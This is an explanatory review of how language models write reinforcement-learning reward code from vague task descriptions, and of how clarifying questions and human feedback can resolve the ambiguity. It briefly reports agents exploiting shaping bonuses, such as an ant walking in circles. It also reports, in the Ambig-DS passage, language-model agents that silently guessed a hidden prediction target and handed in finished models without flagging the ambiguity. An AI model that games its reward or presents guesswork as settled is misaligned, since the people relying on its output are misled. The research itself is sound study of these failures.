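# Clarifying questions and human feedback when language models write reward functions from ambiguous task descriptions

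## From a task description to a reward function

Reinforcement learning trains a software agent, such as a simulated robot or a car in a racing game, by trial and error. The agent repeatedly observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. The reward function is the rule that computes this number, and the policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. During training, an algorithm keeps adjusting the policy to make the total reward in an episode as large as possible. A rollout is a recording of one run of the policy, which people usually watch as a video.

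The reward function is the only definition of the task that training uses, and people find it hard to write. *EUREKA* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners in which 92% reported designing rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% said the resulting rewards were sub-optimal.

Since 2023 researchers have used language models to write reward functions. A person describes the task in a sentence or paragraph of ordinary language, the model turns this description into reward code (a reward function in the form of a program), and a standard algorithm trains a policy on that code. Eureka and the system introduced in *TEXT2REWARD* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) both work this way. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey, classes reward code among the uses of language that define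 a task before any policy runs. Its requirements are that the code compile, run and accurately reflect what the original words meant. A computer can check the first two, but the person who wrote the description has to judge the third. Systems differ in whether and when they consult that person.

### Sparse rewards and shaping

The obvious reward for a task is 1 when the agent finishes and 0 the rest of the time, but an agent acting at random may never finish and so never receive the 1. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained agents in a small grid world where they had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square. Agents succeeded in 2.3% of episodes with only the final reward, and in 100% with hand-written bonuses for the steps along the way. Adding such bonuses is called reward shaping, and it makes up much of the reward code that language models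 write.

An arbitrary shaping bonus can change which policy is best, as *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains. A 1999 theorem by Andrew Ng and colleagues identifies a safe form. The designer assigns every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential, which might be higher the closer the agent is to the goal. When the agent moves from *s* to *s′*, it receives a bonus of γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*), where γ is the discount factor, a number a little below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Over an endless run, the discounted bonuses cancel except for −Φ(starting state), whatever the agent does in between, so the ranking of policies stays the same. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that single steps around a loop can still give a positive bonus, but no amount of looping can raise the discounted total. The description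 people sometimes give, that "going round in a loop earns nothing", is therefore slightly inaccurate.

A language model can write reward functions that don't follow this form. One function that a model wrote for the key-and-door task gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to collect reward by walking in circles and finished the task about 5% of the time.

### The reward generation problem

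Ma and colleagues state the problem formally in the Eureka paper. Let *M* be the world the agent acts in, meaning its states, the available actions and how actions change states. Let *A* be the training algorithm, so that *A*(*R*) is the policy it produces by training on reward function *R* in *M*. Let *F* be a fitness function that scores any finished policy. Given a string *l* that describes the task, the problem is to output reward code *R* that makes *F*(*A*(*R*)) as large as possible.

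*F* scores policies, not code, so scoring *R* requires training a policy on it first. The description *l* does not appear in the quantity to maximise. It is only a hint about *F*, which takes precedence where the two disagree.

In Eureka's benchmark tasks they can disagree a lot. One description reads "To open the cabinet door", and its fitness function returns 1 if the door has opened past a threshold of 0.39 and 0 otherwise, regardless of how the robot opened it. Another asks for a humanoid that runs as fast as possible, and its fitness function measures progress and ignores gait. But a fitness function like these lets a computer do the searching. Eureka trains on a batch of candidate rewards, keeps the one with the best score and asks the model to improve on it.

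Often there is no such function. Ma and colleagues concede that *F* may not match what people want, and that for open-ended tasks it may not exist. A different group, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), assume in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* that *F* is unavailable during the search. Their example is a racing agent that should win while showing good sportsmanship. Most people would recognise that behaviour, but hardly anyone could write a formula for it. In some cases, they write, *F* exists only in a user's mind. The task description is then imperfect because language is vague, and the user refines their idea of a good agent by watching agents behave.

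The problem is harder when the score *F* is in someone's head than when it is merely hidden. The only way to query it is to show that person something and ask, which takes their time, and the answer may change with what they have seen. A system without *F* has to get its guidance from somewhere. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) roughly characterises Text2Reward and REvolve (another system that turns human feedback into reward code) as often needing a person, and Eureka as needing extensive search.

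### What makes a description ambiguous

A task description *l* is ambiguous, or underspecified, when at least two reward functions, *R*₁ and *R*₂, fit its words and the person prefers the behaviour of *A*(*R*₁) to that of *A*(*R*₂). The comparison must assume that training went well on both. Otherwise, a reward function that no agent could learn from would count as a second reading of the description, even though the difference in behaviour came from failed training.

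A task description can be clear even when infinitely many reward functions fit it, as with "reach the goal square", because different reward functions can favor the same policy. Doubling every reward, for example, doesn't change which policy is best. Neither does potential-based shaping, which shifts the value of all policies from a given starting state by the same amount and so preserves their order, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves.

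Sometimes a task description leaves out a single detail, as in the *Masked IRL* (2025) command "Stay away", which doesn't specify from what. More often it leaves out several, some more important than others. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which deals with software tasks, distinguishes this wider gap from ambiguity over a single point, but the definition here covers both. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026) includes an example of the wider gap, in which a robot has to move all the apples and eggs from a dining table to the sink. The user also wants it to avoid a stool on its way to pick up or put down an egg, and to switch to a different type of object each time. Nobody could infer these two preferences from the task description. The same description would be less ambiguous for a user who didn't have them, so ambiguity depends on the user as well as the wording.

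### Three failures that look alike on video

A video of a robot doing the wrong thing does not show why it went wrong. The reward function may rest on a misreading of what the person wanted, it may be right but too hard to learn from, or its code may not do what the comments describe. The person can fix only the first of these problems by explaining what they meant.

Xie and colleagues illustrate misread intent with an instruction that is ambiguous in the strict sense. A user tells a robot to open a cabinet without specifying whether to pull the handle or the edge of the door. Either will open the cabinet, but pulling the handle is less likely to damage the furniture and the robot. A robot that pulls the edge may have learned its reward perfectly, and a fitness function like Eureka's, which measures only how far the door has opened, would give it the maximum score.

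The cabinet example is hypothetical, though, and the question rarely arises in the benchmark tasks. The code that GPT-4 wrote for Text2Reward's cabinet task already rewards the gripper for getting close to the handle. The instruction for a related task, from another benchmark the paper uses, is "Open a drawer by its handle." So the model, or whoever prepared the environment and the wording, had settled the question before any user could give feedback.

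Their other example is "clean up the desk". They hold that it expresses the same intent as a longer instruction, to pick up the items on the desk and put them in the drawer below. The longer version adds intermediate goals, which make learning easier. On that account, the short version yields a reward that is too hard to learn from, because the robot rarely succeeds by chance. This seems right but incomplete, because the longer instruction also specifies the drawer. If the user would have minded finding everything in a heap on the floor, the short version was ambiguous as well as hard to learn from.

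The Eureka paper includes a good example of code that contradicts its own description, although Ma and colleagues present it as a successful improvement. The task is for a robot hand to turn an object to a target orientation. The model's second attempt included a penalty described as discouraging large angular velocities, to encourage stable spinning. With *v* for the object's speed of rotation, the penalty in the code is zero up to *v* = 5 and exp(−10(*v* − 5)) above that. The minus sign in the exponent makes the penalty shrink as the object speeds up. The penalty is about 0.37 at a speed of 5.1 but about 0.00005 at 6, so an object that spins far too fast receives almost no penalty. The fitness score still rose from 9.29 to 10.43 with the new reward. No one could have detected the mistake from the score, or probably from a video.

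Automatic checks don't test for this kind of error. First drafts of reward code often have syntax errors or refer to variables that don't exist, and running the code catches these mistakes. In Text2Reward, feeding error messages back to the model cut the error rate from 10% to near zero. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) describes tests of whether the code runs and returns output of the right shape and type, but the upside-down penalty would pass all of them.

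Generated reward functions can fail even when the task is unambiguous. In the key-and-door task, everyone agrees on what success is, so no clarifying question about the user's wishes would help. When Wang and colleagues had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, write the reward in one attempt, success averaged 58.3% with a standard deviation of 47.3 points, because some functions worked almost perfectly and others hardly at all. When they crossed generated functions with training seeds, differences between the functions accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation (with a wide interval, from 66% to 100%).

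When they audited the failures, they found misuse of the environment's interface, such as mixed-up action numbers, and, more rarely, bonuses too small to guide learning. They also found the walking in circles described earlier, which is hard to classify because the code did reward forward steps as written and nothing suggests that the model misunderstood the goal. For practical purposes it belongs with the coding faults, since fixing it means changing the program rather than the description.

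Training metrics can help to tell the cases apart. Wang and colleagues flag runs with high reward but low success, which suggests that the agent is collecting bonuses without doing the task. They use a different flag when both are low, which suggests that the shaping is too weak. These rules can be wrong. In a small test with three seeds per condition, switching off the high-reward, low-success warning raised success on another grid task from 71% to 100%, apparently because false alarms had been prompting needless rewrites. Both rules also need a success rate. If the user's idea of success has not been turned into a measure, only the reward curve and the video are available. A rising curve alongside behaviour that looks wrong suggests misread intent or faulty code, but does not show which.

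### Where a person can enter the loop

Most of these systems run the same loop. The language model receives the task description and information about the environment: source code in Eureka, a compact Python outline in Text2Reward, and a commented list of variables in the Gran Turismo system. It writes reward code, and an automatic check returns any errors. Training with this reward produces a policy, and running the policy produces a rollout. Scores or comments then go back to the language model, which rewrites the reward. One pass through this loop is a round, and a person can intervene at four points in it.

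| Point of entry | What the person has to go on | What can come to light |
|---|---|---|
| Before the code | The description, and perhaps questions about it | Gaps in the stated intent |
| On reading the code | The program and its comments | Faulty code, and readings of the task the person did not intend |
| After watching a rollout | A video, sometimes with a learning curve | Any of the three failures, with little to separate them |
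| When choosing among candidates | Rollouts from several policies | Which behaviour the person prefers, but not why |

In Text2Reward, a person gives feedback after the rollout. They see the video and the learning curve but no code, so that people who can't program can take part. Eureka also has a version in which a person comments on the behaviour. In the Gran Turismo system, a model that can interpret video compares the trained agents in pairs and picks a winner, and a person then writes comments on the winner alone. If the person would have picked a different agent, they may never see it.

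Asking clarifying questions before the code is written is the quickest kind of help, because no policy has been trained yet, and training a single policy in Text2Reward took between half an hour and ten hours. But the questions work only if the person already knows the answers. Someone who has never seen a robot yank a cabinet open by the edge of its door may not think to rule it out. A person reading the code could catch the inverted penalty before any training began, but only by working out what the minus sign does.

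## Asking questions before the reward is written

A system can ask the person what a task description means before it writes any reward code. Take the command "make the ant lie down", where the ant is a simulated four-legged robot common in reinforcement learning research. A model could ask "Should it end up on its belly or on its back?" and write the reward once it has the answer. Without that question, the person may watch a trained ant come to rest on its back and then type that it should be the other way up. This written feedback gives the model the same information, but only after a training run, and only if the person spots the problem in a video. To ask beforehand, however, the model has to notice that the description is ambiguous without seeing any behaviour.

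### Reward-writing systems seldom ask

Eureka and Text2Reward write the first reward function without asking the user any questions, and the usual prompt leaves little room for one. *RF-Agent* (2026), which describes a system that searches a tree of reward functions, reprints the basic prompt for all the language-model methods it compares. The prompt gives the model the role of a reward engineer, sets the goal of writing a reward function for the task "described in text", and shows the form the function should take. *MLREF* (2026) uses the same wording. Where structured output is needed, it adds that the answer must be a single data object with no extra text, which leaves the model nowhere to mention an ambiguity it noticed while reasoning.

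Some systems have the model fill the gaps by itself. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) first expands the user's sentence into a longer specification that names the physical signals that matter and the failures to expect. After each training run, a model that can interpret video compares the behaviour with this specification. If the expansion misread the user, these checks would tend to confirm the misreading. The risk was probably small in the experiments, because many of the tasks were gaits such as a trot or a canter, which have standard meanings that a model can recall. People preferred the resulting behaviour to that of rival systems in 51% to 63% of comparisons.

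The system in *Language Models as Efficient Reward Function Searchers for Custom-Environment Multi-Objective Reinforcement* (2024) asks the user for input while it writes the reward, but to fill gaps in the description of the environment rather than to clarify the user's intent. When the environment lacks a variable that the reward needs, the model may make one up and prompt the user to complete it.

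*Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (2024) comes closest to using a real clarifying question. GPT-4 reads a command and information about the user's demonstrations, then proposes several preferences the user might have. If it is unsure which is right, it can ask the user. It uses the answer to build a state abstraction, a reduced description of the world that keeps only what matters for the task. This is a step towards a reward, but not yet reward code.

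No well-known system seems to ask about intent and then write reward code from the answer. This is a little surprising, since asking a question takes little time or compute compared with a training run. The benchmarks are probably part of the reason. If a fitness function already defines success, a person's answer can't raise the score much, so researchers who measure progress by that score have no reason to add the question.

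### Choosing the most informative question

A method for choosing questions does exist, although its inventors tried it on guessing games and ordinary programs. Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, call a request ambiguous when more solutions meet its stated requirements than the person would accept. "Write a function to search for an item in a list" fits a program that returns the item's position and also one that returns only true or false. Each answer from the user adds a requirement and rules out some of the programs. The method runs as follows:

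1. The model samples a set of candidate solutions that fit everything the person has said so far.
2. It writes several candidate questions.
3. For every question and every candidate solution, it predicts the answer the person would give if that solution were the one they had in mind.
4. It scores each question by its expected information gain.
5. It asks the question with the highest score, adds the answer to the task description and starts again.

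Expected information gain is the average reduction in uncertainty that an answer would bring. Write *h* for what the person has in mind, *q* for a question and *a* for an answer. Then

EIG(*q*) = H(*h*) − Σₐ p(*a*) H(*h* | *a*)

where H is Shannon entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is the uncertainty now. The second is the uncertainty left after each possible answer, weighted by how likely that answer is. If every candidate implies exactly one answer, the formula reduces to the entropy of the answers themselves, −Σₐ p(*a*) log₂ p(*a*), and the model only has to count. With 20 equally likely candidates, a yes-or-no question that splits them ten and ten is worth 1 bit. One that splits them nineteen and one is worth about 0.29.

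Questions with more possible answers can yield more information. The most informative question would list every candidate and ask which is right, but the user would then have to examine them all. Kobalczyk and colleagues prefer questions that have few possible answers and divide the candidates evenly among them.

They also give every candidate the same weight, even though a language model could estimate how likely each one is. They worry that the estimate reflects what most people would want, while the user who needs a question may well want something else.

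Applying the method to rewards requires care in choosing what to sample, because many reward functions favour the same policy. Twenty sampled programs might contain fifteen versions of one interpretation. Asking whether a bonus should be 0.5 or 1 could split the programs evenly without revealing what the user wants. It would make more sense to sample short descriptions of the finished behaviour, such as "on its belly with its legs folded", merge those that mean the same thing, and write code only for the description that remains after the user answers.

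Descriptions also reduce the computation needed for step 3. A computer can run a candidate program to find out how it would answer a test question, but finding out what position an ant would lie in under a candidate reward requires training the ant on that reward. The model can read the answer from the description instead.

### How much question selection helps

In the first test of the method, a model could ask another model ten yes-or-no questions to identify a hidden animal. It then ranked ten guesses by likelihood, scoring 10 if the right animal came first and 0 if it was missing. GPT-3.5 averaged 6.2 when it asked whichever of five candidate questions had the highest expected information gain at each turn. It averaged 5.1 when the model itself chose among five candidates, and 4.9 when it asked the first question it generated.

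For the stronger GPT-4o-mini, the corresponding scores were 6.8, 6.6 and 5.5. Most of the benefit for this model came from having several questions to choose from, and the explicit calculation added little. Weighting the candidate animals by the model's own probabilities did worse than equal weights for both models (4.1 for GPT-3.5 and 6.0 for GPT-4o-mini), which supports the worry about relying on the model's estimates of what is likely.

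The second test is closer to reward code because the solutions are programs. Each question was whether a given input should produce a given output, and a reference program answered yes or no in place of the user. Kobalczyk and colleagues then measured how many newly written programs passed hidden tests.

| Problems and model | No questions | Four questions, no selection | Four questions, selected for information |
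|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (simple), GPT-3.5 | about 44% | 70.8% | 85.6% |
| HumanEval (simple), GPT-4o-mini | about 70% | 79.6% | 81.5% |
| APPS (harder), GPT-3.5 | about 32% | 62.4% | 71.3% |
| APPS (harder), GPT-4o-mini | about 36% | 62.9% | 75.3% |

They conclude that selection matters less for more capable models. The advantage fell from 15 points to 2 on the simple HumanEval problems but rose from 9 points to 12 on the harder ones, so the drop on HumanEval may only mean that GPT-4o-mini had less room to improve there. Both models are now several generations old, and the results don't show whether a current model would need the calculation at all.

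It is also hard to say how much of the improvement came from resolving ambiguity. The researchers picked problems that the models often failed, but a model can fail a clear problem too. They acknowledge that a confirmed pair of input and output helps a model write a correct program whether or not the problem is ambiguous. The answers also came from a reference program, not from a person who might hesitate, misread a question or change their mind.

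The method uses more computation than asking directly. With 20 candidates and 5 questions, predicting every answer takes 100 calls to the model, on top of 25 to generate the candidates and questions. That is a lot for a chatbot but very little compared with a training run of half an hour or more.

### Earlier methods that ask about rewards

Researchers used information gain to choose questions for reward designers before language models could write reward code. This work started from *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017), which treats the reward function a designer writes as evidence about what the designer wants. The designer considered only certain training environments, so it is reasonable to infer that the function leads to good behaviour there, but risky to infer much about other environments. For instance, if lava never appears in training, a reward function that ignores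 lava doesn't show whether the designer minds the robot driving through it. The method therefore considers all the reward functions that would explain the designer's choice.

Sören Mindermann and colleagues (2018) turned this into a series of questions in *Active Inverse Reward Design*. The designer sees a small set of reward functions and picks the one that works best in the training environment. The system updates its beliefs about the true reward, then chooses the next set to maximise expected information gain. Even a choice between two flawed functions is useful, because it shows which flaw the designer minds more. The rewards inferred this way did substantially better in new environments than those from the 2017 method. However, people who can't program, the intended users of a system like Text2Reward, may find it hard to compare reward functions.

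A newer method shows the person movements instead of formulas. In the experiments in *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot first learns from demonstrations of a task, such as carrying a mug of coffee across a cluttered table. People can't attend to everything at once, so they might steer carefully around the laptop but forget about their distance from a bystander. The robot works out which features it learned well from the demonstrations and which are still uncertain, and a language model helps to identify those that don't matter for the task. The robot keeps what it learned about the first kind, discards its conclusions about the uncertain ones, and assumes that the weights of the irrelevant ones are close to zero.

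Nearly all the remaining uncertainty is then about the features left open, so choosing questions by information gain produces pairs of movements that differ only in those features. The person says which movement they prefer, and the robot explains which features to concentrate on. In simulation, starting from the corrected beliefs beat the standard approach by up to 30.8% when the robot asked few questions. In a user study, the corrected beliefs and the explanations each improved the reward the robot recovered, and combining them improved it further.

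These methods all assume that a person or a language model has already listed the features, and that the reward is a weighted sum of them. Open-ended questioning requires neither assumption. In 2023 Belinda Li and colleagues introduced GATE (generative active task elicitation), in which a language model interviews the user by asking open or yes-or-no questions, or by giving examples to label. According to Kobalczyk and colleagues, who build on this work, answering the questions took less effort than writing a detailed prompt and drew out more, including considerations that the users had not thought of before. In GATE, the model uses its own judgement to choose which question to ask, and the information-gain method is meant to improve on that judgement.

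### A worked example: which question about the ant?

The most informative question isn't always the most useful one. Suppose a model has the command "make the ant lie down" and considers four interpretations. (Xie and colleagues did give Text2Reward a command like this, but the numbers below are invented.)

| | Legs spread | Legs folded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belly down | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
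| Belly up | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The model can ask about the legs or about the orientation. The answer about the legs will be "spread" with probability 0.6 and "folded" with probability 0.4, so its information gain is −0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4, or 0.97 bits. For orientation the split is 0.7 to 0.3, which gives 0.88 bits. Information gain favours the question about the legs. (If the model gave all four interpretations equal weight, as Kobalczyk and colleagues recommend, both questions would be worth exactly 1 bit and the choice would be a coin toss.)

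Suppose the user cares a lot about orientation and hardly at all about legs. Training an ant to lie the wrong way up gives a loss of 1, getting the legs wrong gives a loss of 0.1, and getting both wrong gives a loss of 1.1. If the model doesn't ask a question, its best choice is belly down with legs spread. The orientation will be wrong with probability 0.3 and the legs with probability 0.4, so the expected loss is 0.3 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34.

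If the model asks about orientation, it removes the expected loss of 0.30 from guessing orientation wrong. The expected loss of 0.04 for the legs remains, because spread legs are still the better guess after either answer. Asking about the legs removes only that 0.04. Belly down is still the better guess whatever the user says, so the expected loss of 0.30 for orientation remains.

| Question | Information gain | Expected cost afterwards | Saving |
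|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.34 | – |
| Are the legs spread or folded? | 0.97 bits | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Belly down or belly up? | 0.88 bits | 0.04 | 0.30 |

The benefit of asking a question is its value of information, the average reduction in loss from acting on the wrong intent. In general, this is the lowest expected loss the model can achieve without asking, minus the average of the lowest expected losses it can achieve after each answer. It is zero when no answer would change the reward function the model writes, however many bits the answer carries.

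Value of information should therefore decide which question to ask. It can also determine when to stop, because the savings from a question and the user's time can be measured on the same scale. If the burden of answering a question is equivalent to 0.05, the model should ask about orientation but not about the legs. Information gain alone can't determine when to stop, because the value of a bit depends on what the answer affects. Kobalczyk and colleagues subtract a penalty for each question in their general formula, but their experiments give every question the same penalty and treat all errors as equally bad.

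The model also needs an estimate of how bad each error would be, which the user hasn't given either, but a rough guess will often be enough. In this example, asking about the legs reduces the expected loss by 0.4 times the loss from getting the legs wrong, and asking about orientation reduces it by 0.3 times the loss from getting orientation wrong. The model should therefore ask about the legs first only if an error there is at least three quarters as bad as an error about orientation. If both errors are equally bad, the legs question has the higher value as well as the higher information gain. Information gain is therefore a fair substitute for value when all the mistakes matter about equally, but a poor one when a description leaves open one important thing and several trivial ones.

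Robotics researchers have already used value in this sense. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023), a robot that is unsure of its task can ask a person to choose between two actions. It calculates each question's value from the return it expects after getting the answer, and it tries to ask as few questions as possible.

Some questions are also hard to answer. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) describes an older selection rule that could present two options too similar for people to tell apart. Information gain avoids this if the formula allows for errors, because it then subtracts the uncertainty caused by the person's mistakes. If users can't quite picture the ant's legs and answer that question correctly only 80% of the time, its information gain drops from 0.97 bits to about 0.27, well below that of an orientation question they can answer reliably.

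### Whether models know when to ask

Being able to choose a good question only helps if the model notices that it needs to ask one. Kobalczyk and colleagues don't address that problem. The evidence on it comes from experiments in data analysis, dialogue and household tasks, none of which had a model write a reward function.

The closest work is a benchmark for agents that build predictive models from data, because such an agent has to know what to optimise. *Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) took tasks with clear instructions and removed one essential detail from each. In 51 tasks it hid which column of the data to predict, by giving the right column a neutral name and adding a plausible decoy. In 61 others it removed the scoring rule. Five agents, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, predicted the wrong column in 39% to 63% of the first group. The researchers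 had built the decoys to be indistinguishable from the real targets, so guessing would produce an error rate near 50%. Worryingly, none of the agents flagged the ambiguity in any of those tasks, and they handed in complete, working models.

When the researchers let the agents ask one question and guaranteed a truthful answer, the agents recovered much of the lost performance. But no prompt made them ask at the right times. When prompts encouraged questions, the agents asked about clear tasks too, and when prompts were more cautious, they went back to guessing without asking. An agent writing reward code would be in much the same position as the agents without a scoring rule, although it would usually have a description of the goal.

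Models may still notice the ambiguity. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that they often recognise a query as ambiguous when asked to judge it, but by default answer as if it were fully specified. Giving them retrieved background text made them better at answering and sometimes less likely to flag a problem. Reward-writing prompts contain a lot of background as environment code, so the same might happen there, but nobody has shown this.

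Training can change when a model asks questions. Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, used shopping dialogues in which a customer refers to an item and the model must identify it. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1, and each question deducts 0.1. Under this scoring, asking a question that would settle the matter raises the expected score unless the model is already at least 95% sure. Without this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct asked a question in 51.9% of the cases that needed none and didn't ask in 73.9% of the ambiguous ones. It identified the right item slightly less often than a version that never asked (78.2% against 79.2%).

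The model was probably less confused than these figures suggest, because the prompt only told it to respond as a shopping assistant, and most of its "questions" were offers to put something in the cart. After training on examples of ideal behaviour, it asked in every ambiguous case and in no clear one. However, the model could see a list of the items the customer might mean, so it could learn to ask whenever the list had more than one entry. A version with a separately trained component for deciding when to ask did almost exactly this, asking as long as more than one item remained. A reward-writing system can't rely on this check, because it isn't given a list of the possible meanings of an instruction like "lie down".

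The model in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) has no such list. It answers questions about financial tables, where a query might leave out the year. With a prompt that allowed it to ask, the untrained model asked for clarification on 32.9% of ambiguous queries and 41.0% of clear ones, which is worse than asking at random. The researchers then trained it with two additional rewards, a method they call CIGAsk. The first rewards the model for asking about ambiguous queries and penalizes it for not asking about them or for asking about clear ones. The second measures how much the user's reply raises the probability that a fixed copy of the model assigns to the correct answer. After training, the model asked on 87.3% of ambiguous queries and 26.0% of clear ones.

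When the researchers removed the first reward, the rate at which the model asked questions about ambiguous queries fell to 17.1%. Without the second reward, the model still asked fairly often (76.3%) but gave worse answers afterwards. So it seems to need separate training in when to ask and what to ask.

The trained model still asks a lot of unnecessary questions. Only about 16% of the queries in this dataset are ambiguous, and if the test queries have the same mix, roughly three in five of the model's questions concern queries that were already clear. Users might tolerate that if each question takes a few seconds. The training also required a label for every query saying whether it was ambiguous, which reward-writing benchmarks don't provide. Li and colleagues used another language model, which knew the true intent, to play the user.

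*Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes Ask-to-Act, a test in which simulated household robots must also find out what the options are. A robot might be told to bring "the cup" in a home with several cups. It has to search the rooms, notice that there is more than one, and ask about colour, size or location. A small model trained for the task succeeded in 89.8% of episodes in unfamiliar homes and 65.2% of episodes with new combinations of ambiguity. GPT-4o, working from camera images without special training, succeeded in 25.2% and 19.8%, respectively.

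GPT-4o seems to have struggled mostly with seeing and searching. With a complete written inventory of the home and a few worked examples, it succeeded 96.2% and 94.7% of the time, better than the trained model. This is encouraging for reward writing, where the model gets a written description of the environment, although that description lists variables rather than the things a user might mean.

The training depended on rewarding good questions. A model rewarded only for finishing the task never succeeded, and one rewarded for intermediate steps, such as picking up the right cup, reached 34.9% in unfamiliar homes. The successful model asked about two and a half times as many questions as the tasks required. When Ramrakhya and colleagues trained versions with different limits on the number of questions, the versions allowed more questions succeeded more often but also asked more unnecessary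 ones. How many questions to allow depends again on how much a question burdens the user and how serious a mistake would be.

### Clarifying an instruction without asking

If the person has already shown the robot what to do, the model may be able to work out what a command means without asking. *Masked IRL* deals with commands such as "Stay away", given to a robot arm carrying a mug near a table, a laptop and a person. The model, GPT-5, receives the command, a recording of the user's demonstration, and the shortest path between the demonstration's start and end points. It then looks for differences between the two paths. If the demonstrated path bends around the laptop while the shortest path goes over it, the command probably means "Stay away from the laptop".

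A second model, GPT-4o, uses the clarified command to mark which parts of the state matter, such as the positions of the arm and the laptop. Training then penalises the learned reward if it changes when irrelevant parts change. This reward is a neural network that learns from the demonstrations, so the method doesn't produce reward code. However, the clarified command could also be given to a model that writes code.

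The researchers tested ambiguous commands in simulation. Some left out the object ("Stay close") and others gave only the object ("Table"). On average, 76.4% of the model's attempts included the right meaning. The accuracy of the marks, measured by F1, which accounts for both missed items and false alarms, rose from 0.670 with ambiguous commands to 0.783 with clarified ones. Fully clear commands scored 0.882, so clarification closed about half of the gap.

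For preferences the system had not trained on, the full method also picked the better of two movements 21.4% more often than an earlier method working from the ambiguous commands. But the earlier method lacked both the clarified commands and the penalty for irrelevant changes, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of clarification. The test was also easy. It covered six preferences, each about a single object, and the researchers trained the reward on the most accurate of five rounds of clarification, which a real user would have no way to identify.

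A demonstration can also fit more than one meaning of the command, for example when the arm's path avoids both the laptop and the person. The system then keeps all the clarified commands and trains on each. It could instead ask the user to choose from this short list.

The approach works only if a person can demonstrate the task. Guiding a robot arm by hand is fairly easy, but showing a simulated ant how to lie down would mean posing four jointed legs on a screen. Most people would rather describe the pose in words, such as "on its belly".

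## Written criticism of trained behaviour in Text2Reward

Written criticism lets users point out mistakes they may recognise when they see them, even if they couldn't have answered a question in advance.

### Correcting a robot in conversation

*Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (Yu, Gileadi and colleagues, 2023) lets users do this almost in real time. One language model expands the user's instruction into a fuller description of the movement by filling in a template, and another turns that description into a reward. The reward is always a weighted sum of penalties for deviating from targets such as body height or walking speed, so the model only picks the targets and weights. The system uses a planner instead of training a policy. The planner uses a physics simulation to work out the robot's best next movements under the current reward and keeps recalculating them, so the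 user sees the effect of a new reward straight away.

In one demonstration, a user taught a simulated four-legged robot to moonwalk in four instructions. The first three asked it to stand up, ignore the height of its front paws, and moonwalk. The user evidently saw that the result was wrong, because the fourth instruction explained that a moonwalking robot goes backwards while its feet swing as if it were going forwards. GPT-4 had guessed what the word meant, and its prompt encouraged guessing by telling it to use its best judgement if it was unsure of a value.

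In the other demonstration, a robot hand puts an apple in a drawer, again following four instructions. These are successive steps of the task (open the drawer, put the apple in, let go, close the drawer) rather than corrections. Yu and colleagues also tested 17 tasks systematically. A few of those include scripted follow-ups such as "Lift it even higher", but none involve users reacting to what they saw. They did not measure how often a correction works or how many a typical user needs. They also acknowledge that some wishes, such as "walk gracefully", are hard to specify in language.

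*A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) presents a more recent system that stores each spoken or typed correction as a rule for later use. However, these corrections change the robot's control program, not a reward.

### One round of Text2Reward

Text2Reward uses reinforcement learning instead of the planner in Language to Rewards. Xie and colleagues chose this because a planner needs a physics model, which takes experts a lot of extra work to design. Their reward code is also freer in form, with conditions and separate stages. When they adapted the earlier system's style of reward to reinforcement learning, it was usable on only two tasks in one of their benchmarks, partly because it treats every object as a single point. However, reinforcement learning makes the user wait for a policy to train, which can take hours, before seeing what a comment has changed.

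A round begins with a summary of the environment as Python classes, which an expert who knows the environment has to write. The summary for a robot arm includes the gripper's position and degree of openness, a cube's position and velocity, and a function that checks whether the gripper is holding a given object. The prompt also includes advice that rewards for handling objects usually combine the distance from gripper to object, the distance from object to goal, and a penalty for large actions. It then instructs the model to explain what the task means before writing any code. The user doesn't see this explanation, though it could easily reveal an ambiguity.

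The prompt has two versions. The zero-shot version contains no examples of reward code. The few-shot version includes one example, made up of an instruction from another task and its expert-written reward. The system selects this example because its instruction resembles the new one.

Xie and colleagues read 200 reward functions generated without the automatic error check and found faults in 13% of the zero-shot ones and 10% of the few-shot ones. Most of the faulty functions misused part of the environment or referred to a part that didn't exist.

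After the system trains a policy, the user watches a video of it and writes two short texts, one describing what the robot did and one suggesting an improvement. The next prompt contains both texts, the previous code and an instruction to reconsider which steps are missing or wrong. The model writes a new reward function, and the system trains a new policy on it.

This wording implies that the reward code is at fault. The prompt would be the same if the model had misread the instruction or training had gone badly, so the model has to infer the cause from the user's comments.

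### An ant that lay the wrong way up

The ant that served as an example earlier comes from the first feedback experiment, where the instruction was "Control the Ant to lie down". Xie and colleagues print a sample of the code that GPT-4 wrote for this task. At each step the reward is

*R* = −*z* − 0.1(*v*ₓ² + *v*ᵧ² + *v*_z²) − 0.01 Σ *a*ᵢ²

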